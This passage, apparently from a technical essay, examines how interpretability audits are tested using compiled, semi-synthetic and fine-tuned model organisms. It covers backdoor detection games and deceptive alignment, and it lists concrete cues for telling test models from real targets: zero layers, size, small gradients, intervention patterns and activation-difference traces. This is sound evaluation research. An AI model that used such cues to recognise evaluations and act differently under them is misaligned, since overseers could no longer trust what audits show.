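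Rotation is harder to apply to ordinary models because they multiply each coordinate by a learned scale after normalising, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different scales. For RMSNorm models, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) therefore allows only reordering coordinates and changing their signs. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity* avoids the problem by first converting the normalisation to a form without learned scales. The missing scales make a converted model easy to recognise, so an evaluator who converts the test models must also convert the real targets. Rotation also affects honest tools, since a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on the original coordinates will misread the rotated ones unless the evaluator rotates it too.

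A small matrix illustrates what rotation hides. Suppose that an attention head reads from the residual stream and writes back to it through the matrix on the left. Turning the axes by 45 degrees produces the one on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros have gone, which would help disguise compiled transformers, whose weights contain many exact zeros. But the two rows on the right are identical, so the matrix still has rank 1, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single line. Its spectrum, the set of factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, is still 2 and 0. A tool can compute the rank and spectrum in a fraction of a second. The feed-forward layers keep even more of their original structure. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport* proves that transforming the residual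 stream leaves the activations of their hidden units identical, so a tool that runs a standard text through the model and sorts those activations would get the same numbers as before.

*GradMetaNet* (2025) lists further transformations. In a ReLU layer, one can double a hidden unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. In an attention head, the products of query and key vectors determine where the head attends, so one can apply an invertible matrix to the queries and its inverse to the keys. These changes alter the spectra of individual matrices but not their ranks or the attention pattern. Only transformations that leave the model's output unchanged are used, so a scrambled AuditBench model still answers that it is PRISM-4.

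This approach is limited because scrambling replaces each model with a random member of its own family of equivalent models. In the arithmetic example, adding $r$ sends every input to the same uniform distribution, so the distance between tests and real cases falls to zero. Scrambling networks reduces the distance only to that between their families, and a test model and a real target that behave differently belong to different families.

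Scrambling lets an evaluator check a tool without knowing the correct answer, by giving it several scrambled copies of the same real target and comparing its reports. If the reports disagree, at least one is wrong. But a tool that prints "clean" for every real target passes this check, just as a program that always prints 0 passes the first arithmetic test, and audits have no second test that would catch it.

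### Tests that are merely too hard to recognise

A tool has limited computing time, so it might be enough to make recognition too expensive. Let $k$ measure the size of the problem, and let $P_k$ and $Q_k$ be the distributions of test models and real targets at that size. Cryptographers call two such families computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm $D$ that outputs 0 or 1,

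$$\left|\Pr_{m\sim P_k}[D(m)=1] - \Pr_{m\sim Q_k}[D(m)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(k).$$

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of $k$. The quantity on the right is negligible, meaning it eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $k$.

This condition is much weaker than a small total variation distance. Encryption software stretches a random key of 128 bits into a longer string that looks random. If the string has 256 bits, the software can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and truly random strings is almost exactly 1. Yet nobody knows a feasible way to tell the output of a good cipher from random strings. If test models and real targets were as hard to tell apart, any recognition step that the tool could feasibly run would have nearly equal recognition and false recognition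 rates. A tool that recognised 99% of tests would then also mistake about 99% of real targets for tests, and report accurately on them.

The total variation distance in the earlier error bound cannot be replaced with this negligible quantity. Indistinguishability guarantees similar probabilities on test models and real targets only for events that an efficient judge can check, and such a judge cannot check whether the tool's report on a real target is wrong. If an efficient procedure could check this, the auditor would use that procedure instead of the tool.

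Suppose every test model is clean, every real target contains a flaw that no efficient algorithm can detect, and the two groups are computationally indistinguishable. A tool that always prints "clean" then has an error rate of 0% on the tests and 100% on the real targets. The tool has no step for recognising tests, and no efficient judge who sees only the models and the tool's reports can notice the difference in error rates.

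The tool's error rate does carry over from tests to real targets, up to a negligible difference, if we impose a stronger requirement. Let $y$ be the correct report on model $m$, and require that the pairs $(m,y)$ from tests be indistinguishable from those from real targets. A judge who receives a pair can run the tool on $m$ and compare the result with $y$, so a larger difference in error rates would let the judge tell the two groups apart. In the failed case, the pairs are easy to tell apart because $y$ is "clean" in one group and "flawed" in the other.

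The requirement is simpler if, as in the earlier bound on missed flaws, the comparison covers only models with the same flaw. Then $y$ is constant, and only the models themselves need to be indistinguishable. But no theorem establishes that they are. Cryptographic proofs concern objects designed to be indistinguishable, and a model that acquired a flaw by accident in ordinary training was not designed that way.

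### A game between an attacker and a defender

Cryptographic results prove that some planted backdoors are undetectable, even to an examiner who can read every weight. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore ask an easier question. Their defender doesn't have to judge a model as a whole, only whether one particular input is the trigger. The game works as follows:

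1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a given class of functions that output 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees the full description of the function and has to say which case it is.

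The order of the first two steps is essential, as the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others shows. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, $f$ could be the function that outputs 1 at the trigger, and $f^*$ one that outputs 1 at some other random input. The defender would then see a function that outputs 0 on the given input, whichever way the coin fell, and could only guess. When the trigger is chosen after $f$, the attacker almost always has to choose the $f^*$ that outputs 1 at the trigger. The defender then wins nearly every time by rejecting any input on which the function outputs 1.

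With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The class just described has VC dimension 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on two inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with high confidence exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension. To win, the defender trains a new function on a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, repeats this many times with fresh samples, and takes a vote on the input in question. Most samples miss the few inputs where $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the vote predicts what $f$ would have output. The defender rejects if the suspect function's output differs from the vote.

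For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in ten million, the proof allows samples of about two million and gives the defender a win rate of about 99.85%. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, it guarantees nothing better than guessing. ARC's account of its own work, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For the guarantee to be useful on a network with a billion parameters, backdoors would therefore have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The exact strategy also takes exponential time.

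When the defender has to be efficient, the type of function matters more. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for every class that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples, and that an even faster one exists for decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A backdoor that affects few inputs requires a leaf that comes after many checks, because only one input in $2^{30}$ reaches a given leaf at depth 30. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input ends at depth 30 or more with probability below one in a million, so the defender can reject any input that ends very deep.

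Boolean circuits, which are networks of logical gates, are at the other extreme. Under cryptographic assumptions, for any efficient defender there is an attacker, using circuits of moderate size, against whom the defender does not do noticeably better than guessing. ARC says such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. It thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce the worst case, but finds it much more plausible that trained networks are obscure in a looser sense.

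In an interpretability test, the evaluator plays the attacker and the tool plays the defender. The game doesn't distinguish an honest tool from a dishonest one, because the goal of both is to find the plant. It also makes the task easier by giving the defender the trigger half the time. Where a defender fails even with this help, a tool without the trigger must fail too. A defender's success proves less, because in an ordinary audit the tool would first have to find the trigger.

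Christiano and colleagues study the game as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system would behave well in training and badly once it detected cues that training was over. They point out that the comparison is flawed because the game's trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning. ARC concedes that the voting strategy seems to exploit this flaw, and that newly trained functions might well become deceptive in the same way. The voting strategy may therefore be an honest tool that passes tests but fails on real targets, because an evaluator who plants random triggers creates the conditions under which it works.

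### A plant that honest tools cannot find

Suppose that an evaluator did manage to plant a flaw so well that no efficient algorithm could tell the planted models from clean ones. An honest tool $A$ is also an efficient algorithm, and therefore

$$\Pr[A(\text{planted}) = \text{"flawed"}] - \Pr[A(\text{clean}) = \text{"flawed"}] \le \mathrm{negl}(k).$$

A tool that found 90% of the planted flaws would also raise a false alarm on about 90% of clean models. The test would therefore fail every tool that keeps its false alarms low, however good it was, unless its builder had learned the answers some other way.

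Planted models must therefore differ detectably from clean ones, but they can still meet the earlier requirement of resembling real targets with the same flaw. In practice the two aims can conflict, because the trait that reveals the planting may be the same one an honest tool uses to find the flaw.

Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, that can be worked through with 20 input bits. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula differs only on the input whose first 19 bits are 1 and whose last bit is 0. Written in the obvious way, it contains a part that becomes active only when the first 19 bits are all 1, which happens for one random input in 524,288. A tool that looks for parts that are almost never active would find the backdoor. But the same formula has a logically equivalent version in which every gate receives every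 combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula this way removes the sign of planting, which was also the only evidence this tool could have used. They suggest that a defence might rewrite formulas before examining them.

Training records could help an honest tool when a model's weights are too hard to interpret. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the attacker's secret could easily detect the trigger, and they suggest that auditors of real models might use the training data and the rest of the training process in a similar way. But a test model's records include the step that planted the flaw, so a tool that reads them can recognise the test. Withholding the records would remove evidence that the tool would use on a real target.

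## Signs that give away compiled and semi-synthetic transformers

Existing test models fall well short of the theoretical ideal, compiled transformers most of all. A compiler sets all their weights by rule, which leaves regularities that gradient descent does not produce. These regularities are easy to see in a small example program.

### From a program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. A *select* operation determines which positions each position looks at, and an *aggregate* operation averages some value over the selected positions. Together these two do the work of an attention head. The program for the running fraction of "x", which Lindner and colleagues call frac_prevs, has three lines:

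| Line of the program | Result for the text "xacx" | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Feed-forward layer |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones | Attention pattern of one head |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Output of the same head |

Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation separately into a piece of network. It then arranges the pieces in layers. Each variable has its own directions in the residual stream, which are orthogonal to those of every other variable and stay the same in every layer.

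The compiled frac_prevs model has a residual stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, such as the character at that position and its place in the text, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr's transformers always begin with an attention layer, but this program's feed-forward step has to come first. The compiler therefore adds an attention layer at the start and a feed-forward layer at the end, so two of the model's four layers do nothing.

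The working attention head is also unusual because it divides its attention equally among the positions that the program selects and gives the rest practically none. Attention is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, and Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 by default, so an unselected position receives about $e^{-100}$, or $4\times10^{-44}$, times as much attention as a selected one.

### What compression leaves in place

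Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of the weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero. The task uses only a small part of the activations. For example, when the frac_prevs model reads the letter "a" in "xacx", three of the 14 activations at that position are non-zero at the start and four at the end. Ordinary training starts from random weights and rarely produces an exact zero. Developers sometimes set weights to zero afterwards to save memory, so a tool that only counted zeros would make some mistakes. A layer made up entirely of zeros is a much more reliable sign of a compiled model.

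Compiled models also lack superposition, in which a network represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that large language models have superposition, and sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the overlapping features. A compiled model has no overlapping features to separate because each variable has its own direction.

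Other differences come from the compiler's design. Lindner and colleagues left out normalisation, which most transformers have. RASP programs also return one answer at each position, whereas a language model returns probabilities for the next word, so even a tool limited to queries would detect the difference.

Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream as a simple disguise, though this leaves the rank of each matrix unchanged, and compression as a more thorough one. To compress a model, they froze all the compiled weights and trained a single matrix $W$, shared by every layer, which maps the stream to fewer dimensions. Training minimised

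$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{loss}\big(f(x),\hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x)-\hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the original model's output, $h_i(x)$ is the output of its layer $i$, and the hats mark the compressed model. The frac_prevs model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. At 8 dimensions, the variables for position in the text already had overlapping directions, so compression does create some superposition.

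Compressing the model with $W$ does not remove the other signs, because it changes only the coordinates in which the layers read and write. Gupta and colleagues note that all-zero components remain in the compressed model. Multiplying them by $W$ still gives zero, and multiplying any other matrix by $W$ cannot raise its rank.

Compression can also make the answer key inaccurate, because the original program may no longer describe exactly what the model computes. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a sorting program, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The original had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed model seemed to store the place as a single number.

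### A decompiler for compiled weights

RASP programs are slow to write by hand, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried generating them with language models. GPT-4 Turbo got 57 of 101 programs right, with up to five attempts at each, although it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. People wrote the programs that the models could not. The collection has 121 programs, and the largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters.

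Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing interpretability tools but not for developing them, because it is small and its weights differ so much from trained ones in sparsity and rank. Testing and development are hard to keep separate in practice, since repeated testing is itself a form of development.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, built a tool that depends completely on the compiler's regularities. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. The decompiler receives each weight matrix as a list of numbers, along with the matrix's shape and place in the model, and never runs the model.

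On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs behaved the same as the original program. The paper's abstract reports just over 30% exact matches, but on an easier test in which the decompiler saw the correct beginning of the program before each prediction. In that test, only 41% of the outputs were equivalent to the original. The 73% may be somewhat inflated because many of the test programs probably had an equivalent in the training data. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the dataset.

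This is still an impressive result for a tool that is given only weights, but it probably depends heavily on Tracr's fixed rules, which produce a similar pattern of non-zero weights wherever the same operation occurs. Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler only on compiled models, and they acknowledge that weights from gradient descent are dense and unstructured by comparison. They suggest that a later version might detect only certain features, such as backdoors or deceptive tendencies. Such a detector could easily overfit to compiled models if it were trained on them.

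### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues train each InterpBench model using a compiled model as a guide. Their method relies on *interchange interventions*, in which an experimenter runs a model $\mathcal{M}$ on a base input $b$ but gives one internal variable $V$ the value it would have had on a source input $s$. The resulting output is $\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{M},b,s,V)$.

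With "xacx" as the base input for frac_prevs and "axxa" as the source, replacing the base's values of `is_x` (1, 0, 0, 1) with the source's (0, 1, 1, 0) changes the program's output from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. In the InterpBench version of this model, the feed-forward layer of the first block is supposed to compute `is_x`. If it does, replacing that layer's activations on the base input with those from the source should change the output in the same way.

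Interchange intervention training (IIT), an earlier method, makes this agreement a training goal. Let $\mathcal{M}^H$ be the compiled model, $\mathcal{M}^L$ the transformer in training, and $\Pi(V^H)$ the components of $\mathcal{M}^L$ that the experimenter has assigned to the variable $V^H$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^H,b,s,V^H),\ \text{IntInv}\big(\mathcal{M}^L,b,s,\Pi(V^H)\big)\Big).$$

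This method never intervenes on components outside the chosen circuit, so they can end up doing part of the work. The answer key would then be incomplete, even though the transformer gave perfect answers and its circuit components responded correctly. Gupta and colleagues found that this does happen. Their strict version of the method (SIIT) therefore adds a penalty for any component $V^L$ outside the circuit that affects the output:

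$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L,b,s,V^L)\big).$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input. Exchanging the activations of an outside component should not change that output. A third loss trains the model to answer correctly without interventions.

Gupta and colleagues trained 16 main models until they passed both kinds of intervention test on every validation example, which usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor. They later added 69 more, intervening on several outside components at once so that none could learn to act as a backup for another. These 85 models follow compiled programs, 59 of which come from TracrBench. One further model, which brings the total to 86, performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to" with "Ann".

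### Measuring realism

Gupta and colleagues tested whether strict training produces realistic models by comparing its models with "natural" ones, small transformers that learned the same tasks by ordinary training. Among other comparisons, they compared weight histograms for the frac_prevs model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical histograms and has no upper limit.

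The other comparison used ACDC, a circuit discovery tool that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a chosen threshold. At each of many thresholds, the researchers replaced the activations of every component ACDC had rejected with their average values and measured the model's accuracy. They then correlated these accuracies with those of the natural model and averaged the correlation over five tasks.

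| How the model got its weights | KL divergence from natural weights (frac_prevs) | Correlation with natural model under ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr compiler | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Strictly trained models are much closer to natural ones than compiled models are. On most tasks, ACDC also found circuits more easily in compiled models than in strictly trained ones, so a test that uses only compiled models may be too easy. Models trained with the looser method are slightly closer still. Gupta and colleagues consider that difference too small to support any substantial claim, but they plausibly suggest that it arises because the looser method leaves more components unconstrained. If so, the constraint that makes the answer key reliable also makes the model slightly less natural.

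None of this establishes that strictly trained models are hard to recognise, because a histogram ignores each weight's position in its matrix. Randomly shuffling all the weights in a trained matrix would ruin the network, but the divergence between the original and shuffled histograms would be exactly 0.

Even a small divergence can be enough for recognition, because a tool can examine many weights. The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio per weight, which measures how strongly a weight indicates which histogram it came from. If the logarithm is natural and the weights are independent, 100 weights with a divergence of 0.16 give a total of about $100 \times 0.16 = 16$, or odds of nine million to one. But the weights in a matrix are not really independent, and a divergence of 0.16 may not be a sign of strict training, because two natural models with different random starting weights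 might differ by as much. The published figures do not include that comparison.

The comparisons also used models with the same architecture as the compiled ones. The published InterpBench models have smaller attention heads and up to four per layer, so the figures in the table are for models similar but not identical to the ones evaluators would download.

A direct test would be to train a classifier to separate strictly trained models from natural ones of the same shape. Each model takes a few hours to train, so the experiment would need fairly little compute.

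### Signs that the realism tests did not cover

Gupta and colleagues found one sign themselves when they inspected the strictly trained models, which had very small gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's output or error changes when one of its internal numbers changes slightly, and several circuit discovery tools depend on gradients. The researchers think this may be because training continued until the models passed every intervention test. A tool that already computes gradients could easily check whether they are unusually small.

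Small gradients in test models can also lead an honest developer to reject a tool that works well on ordinary models. On the 16 main models, ACDC did significantly better (p ≈ 0.0004) than subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients, whereas an earlier comparison on other circuits had found no significant difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP), another gradient-based method, did badly, but a variant that averages gradients over several steps between two inputs did about as well as ACDC.

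This weakens a common argument for easy test models. Gupta and colleagues say that a technique that fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models, and Thurnherr and Scheurer argue similarly that a tool able to interpret trained transformers should be able to interpret compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues more cautiously call success on compiled models a minimum bar, but add that some methods might depend on features that only real models have. Unusually small gradients could cause this kind of failure, so a failed test needs an explanation before it counts against a tool.

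The strictness loss itself produces a sharper sign. In 11 of the 16 main models, an interchange intervention on any circuit component changed the output practically every time, while interventions on other components almost never did. The difference is less clear in trained language models. Gupta and colleagues measured the same effects in GPT-2 small, using the published circuit for indirect object identification. Interventions changed the output in 2.8% of cases on average for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, and some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside. These averages exclude one feed-forward layer, which the published analysis had not covered, where interventions changed the output almost every time. In InterpBench's own model of the task, the figures were between 48% and 100% for circuit components and at most 0.1% for the others.

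Circuit discovery tools often run interventions of this kind already. A dishonest builder would need to add only a few lines of code to check whether the effects fall into two widely separated groups. The check would still work after any reordering or rotation of the weights, because it depends on what the components do.

Components outside the circuit can still contribute to the output, because the strictness loss only requires them to contribute the same amount whatever the input. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of all the outside components in the frac_prevs model with their averages, none of the model's answers stayed within 0.05 of the original. About 84% stayed within 0.25, but that is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Replacing many activations at once can push any network into states it never reaches in normal use, which may explain much of the damage.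 However, after a related experiment in which they set individual components to zero, Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true. InterpBench's answer key is therefore reliable for interchange interventions and less reliable for other kinds.

### How researchers use InterpBench in 2026

InterpBench dates from 2024 and is still in use. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits by linear regression on recorded activations, on InterpBench's 16 main models and its indirect object model. CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the true ones by an average of 3.16 connections, compared with 2.98 for the improved version of EAP and 3.61 for the original. It took 16 seconds per model, a third of the improved version's time. CircuitLasso does not use gradients, so its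 lead over the original EAP might shrink on models with gradients of normal size.

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 small, Pythia and Gemma 2, whose true circuits are unknown. For GPT-2 small, they used ablation scores instead, which don't require knowing the true circuit.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of the models to test whether AI agents can explain a circuit that has already been located. The agents examined each component, proposed a role for it and ran experiments to check it. The best agent assigned 79% of the components to the right one of five categories, while always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The circuits are very small, with 1.94 components on average.

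Khan and colleagues chose these models partly because an agent is less likely to remember their circuits than famous ones, and they left out indirect object identification for the same reason. This advantage may not last, since they have published descriptions of all 163 components. They also tested the agents on an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of 10 components correctly. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one circuit, and the reference explanations came from earlier human analysis instead of a program.

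In a third study, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, on test models whose circuits are known. The network learned to use a model's activations and gradients to predict which connections belong to its circuit. Across 16 models it had not seen, the median probability that it ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it was 0.946.

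Strict training shaped the new models and the training examples in the same way. It suppresses everything outside the circuit, so the network could score well by learning to recognise suppressed components, which might help little on a model that was not strictly trained. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models. There is no sign yet that learning across models gives the network an unfair advantage, since a method they fitted to each model separately scored 0.950.

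Tan and colleagues also applied strict training to 30 further TracrBench programs, and only 8 of the resulting models reproduced the intended behaviour well enough to keep. An evaluator who wants a private collection of test models of this kind can expect many failures.

### Several circuits per model, and size

Each InterpBench model performs a single task, while a language model performs many with the same components. Gupta and colleagues name models with many circuits as future work. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had already taken up the idea in a 2024 post, *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*. A polysemantic component takes part in several unrelated computations. Models with many circuits could contain enough features for superposition to appear, and interventions on their components might no longer fall into two clear groups. The newer InterpBench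 models use the post's more stable way of combining the three losses, but those in all three 2026 studies still have one task each.

Adding more circuits would not remove the simplest sign, which is size. The largest TracrBench model has 2.7 million parameters. InterpBench's indirect object model has six layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, or roughly 300,000 weights excluding embeddings if its feed-forward layers have the collection's usual proportions. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of the AuditBench models, is about 26,000 times as large as the biggest TracrBench model. A tool that checked the number of layers in the configuration file or the size of the download could identify every compiled or semi-synthetic model as a test without misclassifying any large language model.

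The total variation distance between these test models and large deployed language models is therefore 1, and the error bound based on it gives no protection against a dishonest builder. Making the test models indistinguishable from Gupta and colleagues' natural models would not help, because those are just as small and perform the same narrow tasks, such as counting the letter "x".

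## Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations

Researchers make model organisms from full-sized language models, so size doesn't distinguish them from real audit targets, but the way they learned the planted behaviour might. Most were made by *narrow fine-tuning*, which is extra training on a single kind of text, such as thousands of documents that repeat one false claim. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, presented at ICLR 2026, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this training shifts a model's activations even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning material, and that simple tools can translate the shift into words.

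### The Activation Difference Lens

The method compares a fine-tuned model with its reference model. Both models read the same text $x$, and at position $j$ in the text their middle layers produce the activations $h^{\text{ft}}_j(x)$ and $h^{\text{ref}}_j(x)$. The lens averages the difference over $N$ texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{ref}}_j(x_i)\big)$$

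Minder and colleagues used only the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of 10,000 texts from a general corpus. Averaging the activation differences cancels whatever depends on the particular text and leaves the constant part. For example, differences of (3, 1) on one text and (3, −1) on another average to (3, 0).

That average is a list of up to several thousand numbers. To interpret it, the researchers used an existing technique called Patchscope, which uses a prompt that makes a model repeat things. The prompt contains "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. The researchers replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ and recorded which tokens the model then predicted as most likely. They did this with three different prompts and kept the tokens that ranked high enough in all of them. A language model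 chose from 30 scales the one that gave the most coherent set of tokens.

The researchers also used steering to interpret the difference. They added a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the activations at every position while the model answered 20 ordinary chat prompts, choosing the largest multiple that still left the text coherent. For one model, which had learned false tips about baking cakes, Patchscope returned tokens such as "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a text on a "Cake Baking Method".

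### Results on 33 model organisms

The study covered four families of organisms, made from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Family | Organisms | Training data | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents, usually 40,000 of about 500 tokens each | Belief in a falsehood, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance | Bad advice on that subject and misbehaviour on others |
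| Subliminal learning | 1 | Sequences of numbers | A love of cats |
| Taboo | 6 | Word-guessing games | Hinting at a secret word without revealing it |

At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the planted behaviour, depending on the family and the model. The average activations of either model alone, scored the same way, gave far fewer relevant tokens. A separate language model judged relevance. The researchers tried three different judges, which agreed only moderately with each other (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but all three rated the difference between the two models' activations as much more informative than the activations of a single model.

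Minder and colleagues then gave the tokens and the steered texts to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A chat-only agent had the same task without the tokens or steered texts. A grader that knew the answer marked each description from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Organisms with grade 2 or better | Organisms with grade 4 or better |
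|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent can earn a grade of 2 with a very general answer, such as "business strategy" for documents about why a carmaker's productivity rose. The lens is therefore much better at revealing the subject of the training than its details, but a tool built only to recognise a test may not need the details. It also doesn't need a strong model to read the trace. With a weaker version of GPT-5, the lens agent reached grade 2 on 97% of organisms in a single run, and the chat-only agent on 12%. The GPT-5 chat-only agents did very well on the Taboo models, however, because those models talk openly about the guessing game.

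The reference model does not have to be the exact predecessor. For five false facts in two models, the researchers instead used a version from before chat training as the reference. The difference then included the effects of chat training as well as the false fact. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

### The same lens on ordinary fine-tuning

The trace can identify a test model only if ordinary models lack it. Minder and colleagues applied the lens to three small models from the Qwen and Llama families, comparing each chat version's activations with those of the version before chat training. Steering did not bring the models' output noticeably closer to chat data, and for two of the three models, the lens found no more relevant tokens in the activation difference than in a single model's activations.

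In the third, Qwen3 1.7B, seven of the top 20 tokens at one position (35%) counted as relevant, which is well inside the range for the model organisms. But the tokens were Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" and "on this basis", which hardly indicate a topic. The grader had only a generic description of chat training, because the companies have not published their data. These phrases would probably not mislead a tool that looked for a coherent theme, but they might mislead one that relied on the relevance score alone.

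The researchers also examined three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles images, which others had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite pictures. This training is narrower than chat training but more varied than 40,000 documents about one claim. The token trace was almost absent, and steering showed a slight one. An agent with the lens and no prompts still clearly beat a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. When the agent with the lens was given five prompts, it lost most of this advantage, apparently because it got sidetracked into describing pictures in words, as it could not send the model any. These results suggest that the trace weakens as the training data become more varied. However, the trace may also have been weaker because these models were trained on pictures and the lens used plain text.

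These comparisons support the paper's conclusion that strong traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning. They do not give a recognition rate or a false recognition rate, because nobody chose a cutoff and tested it on new models. Six ordinary models would also be too few to estimate the false recognition rate precisely. Even if a cutoff had classified all six correctly, that rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, assuming the six were a random sample of real targets.

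The six models also lack the planted flaws, so they are not the real targets that the organisms have to resemble. The real target for the cake organism would be a chatbot that picked up the same bad advice from scattered web pages during ordinary training. The study includes no such model, but its explanation of the trace lets us guess what the lens would show.

### Why the trace forms

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model that always leans towards cakes will predict each document slightly better, and no other text in the training data penalises the habit. To test this, they removed the lean and measured what happened to the model's predictions. Let $P$ be the projection onto the direction of $\bar\delta$, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. At every position, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation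 with

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{ref}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose $\bar\delta$ points along the first coordinate, the reference activation is (1, 5), and the fine-tuned activation is (4, 6). The replacement is then (1, 6), which restores the first coordinate to its reference value and keeps the change that fine-tuning made to the second.

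The researchers removed the lean for three false facts in three small models and measured the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models, so the lean had been improving predictions there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the lean had been making their predictions worse. Overfitting would produce this pattern of better predictions on the training data and worse ones elsewhere.

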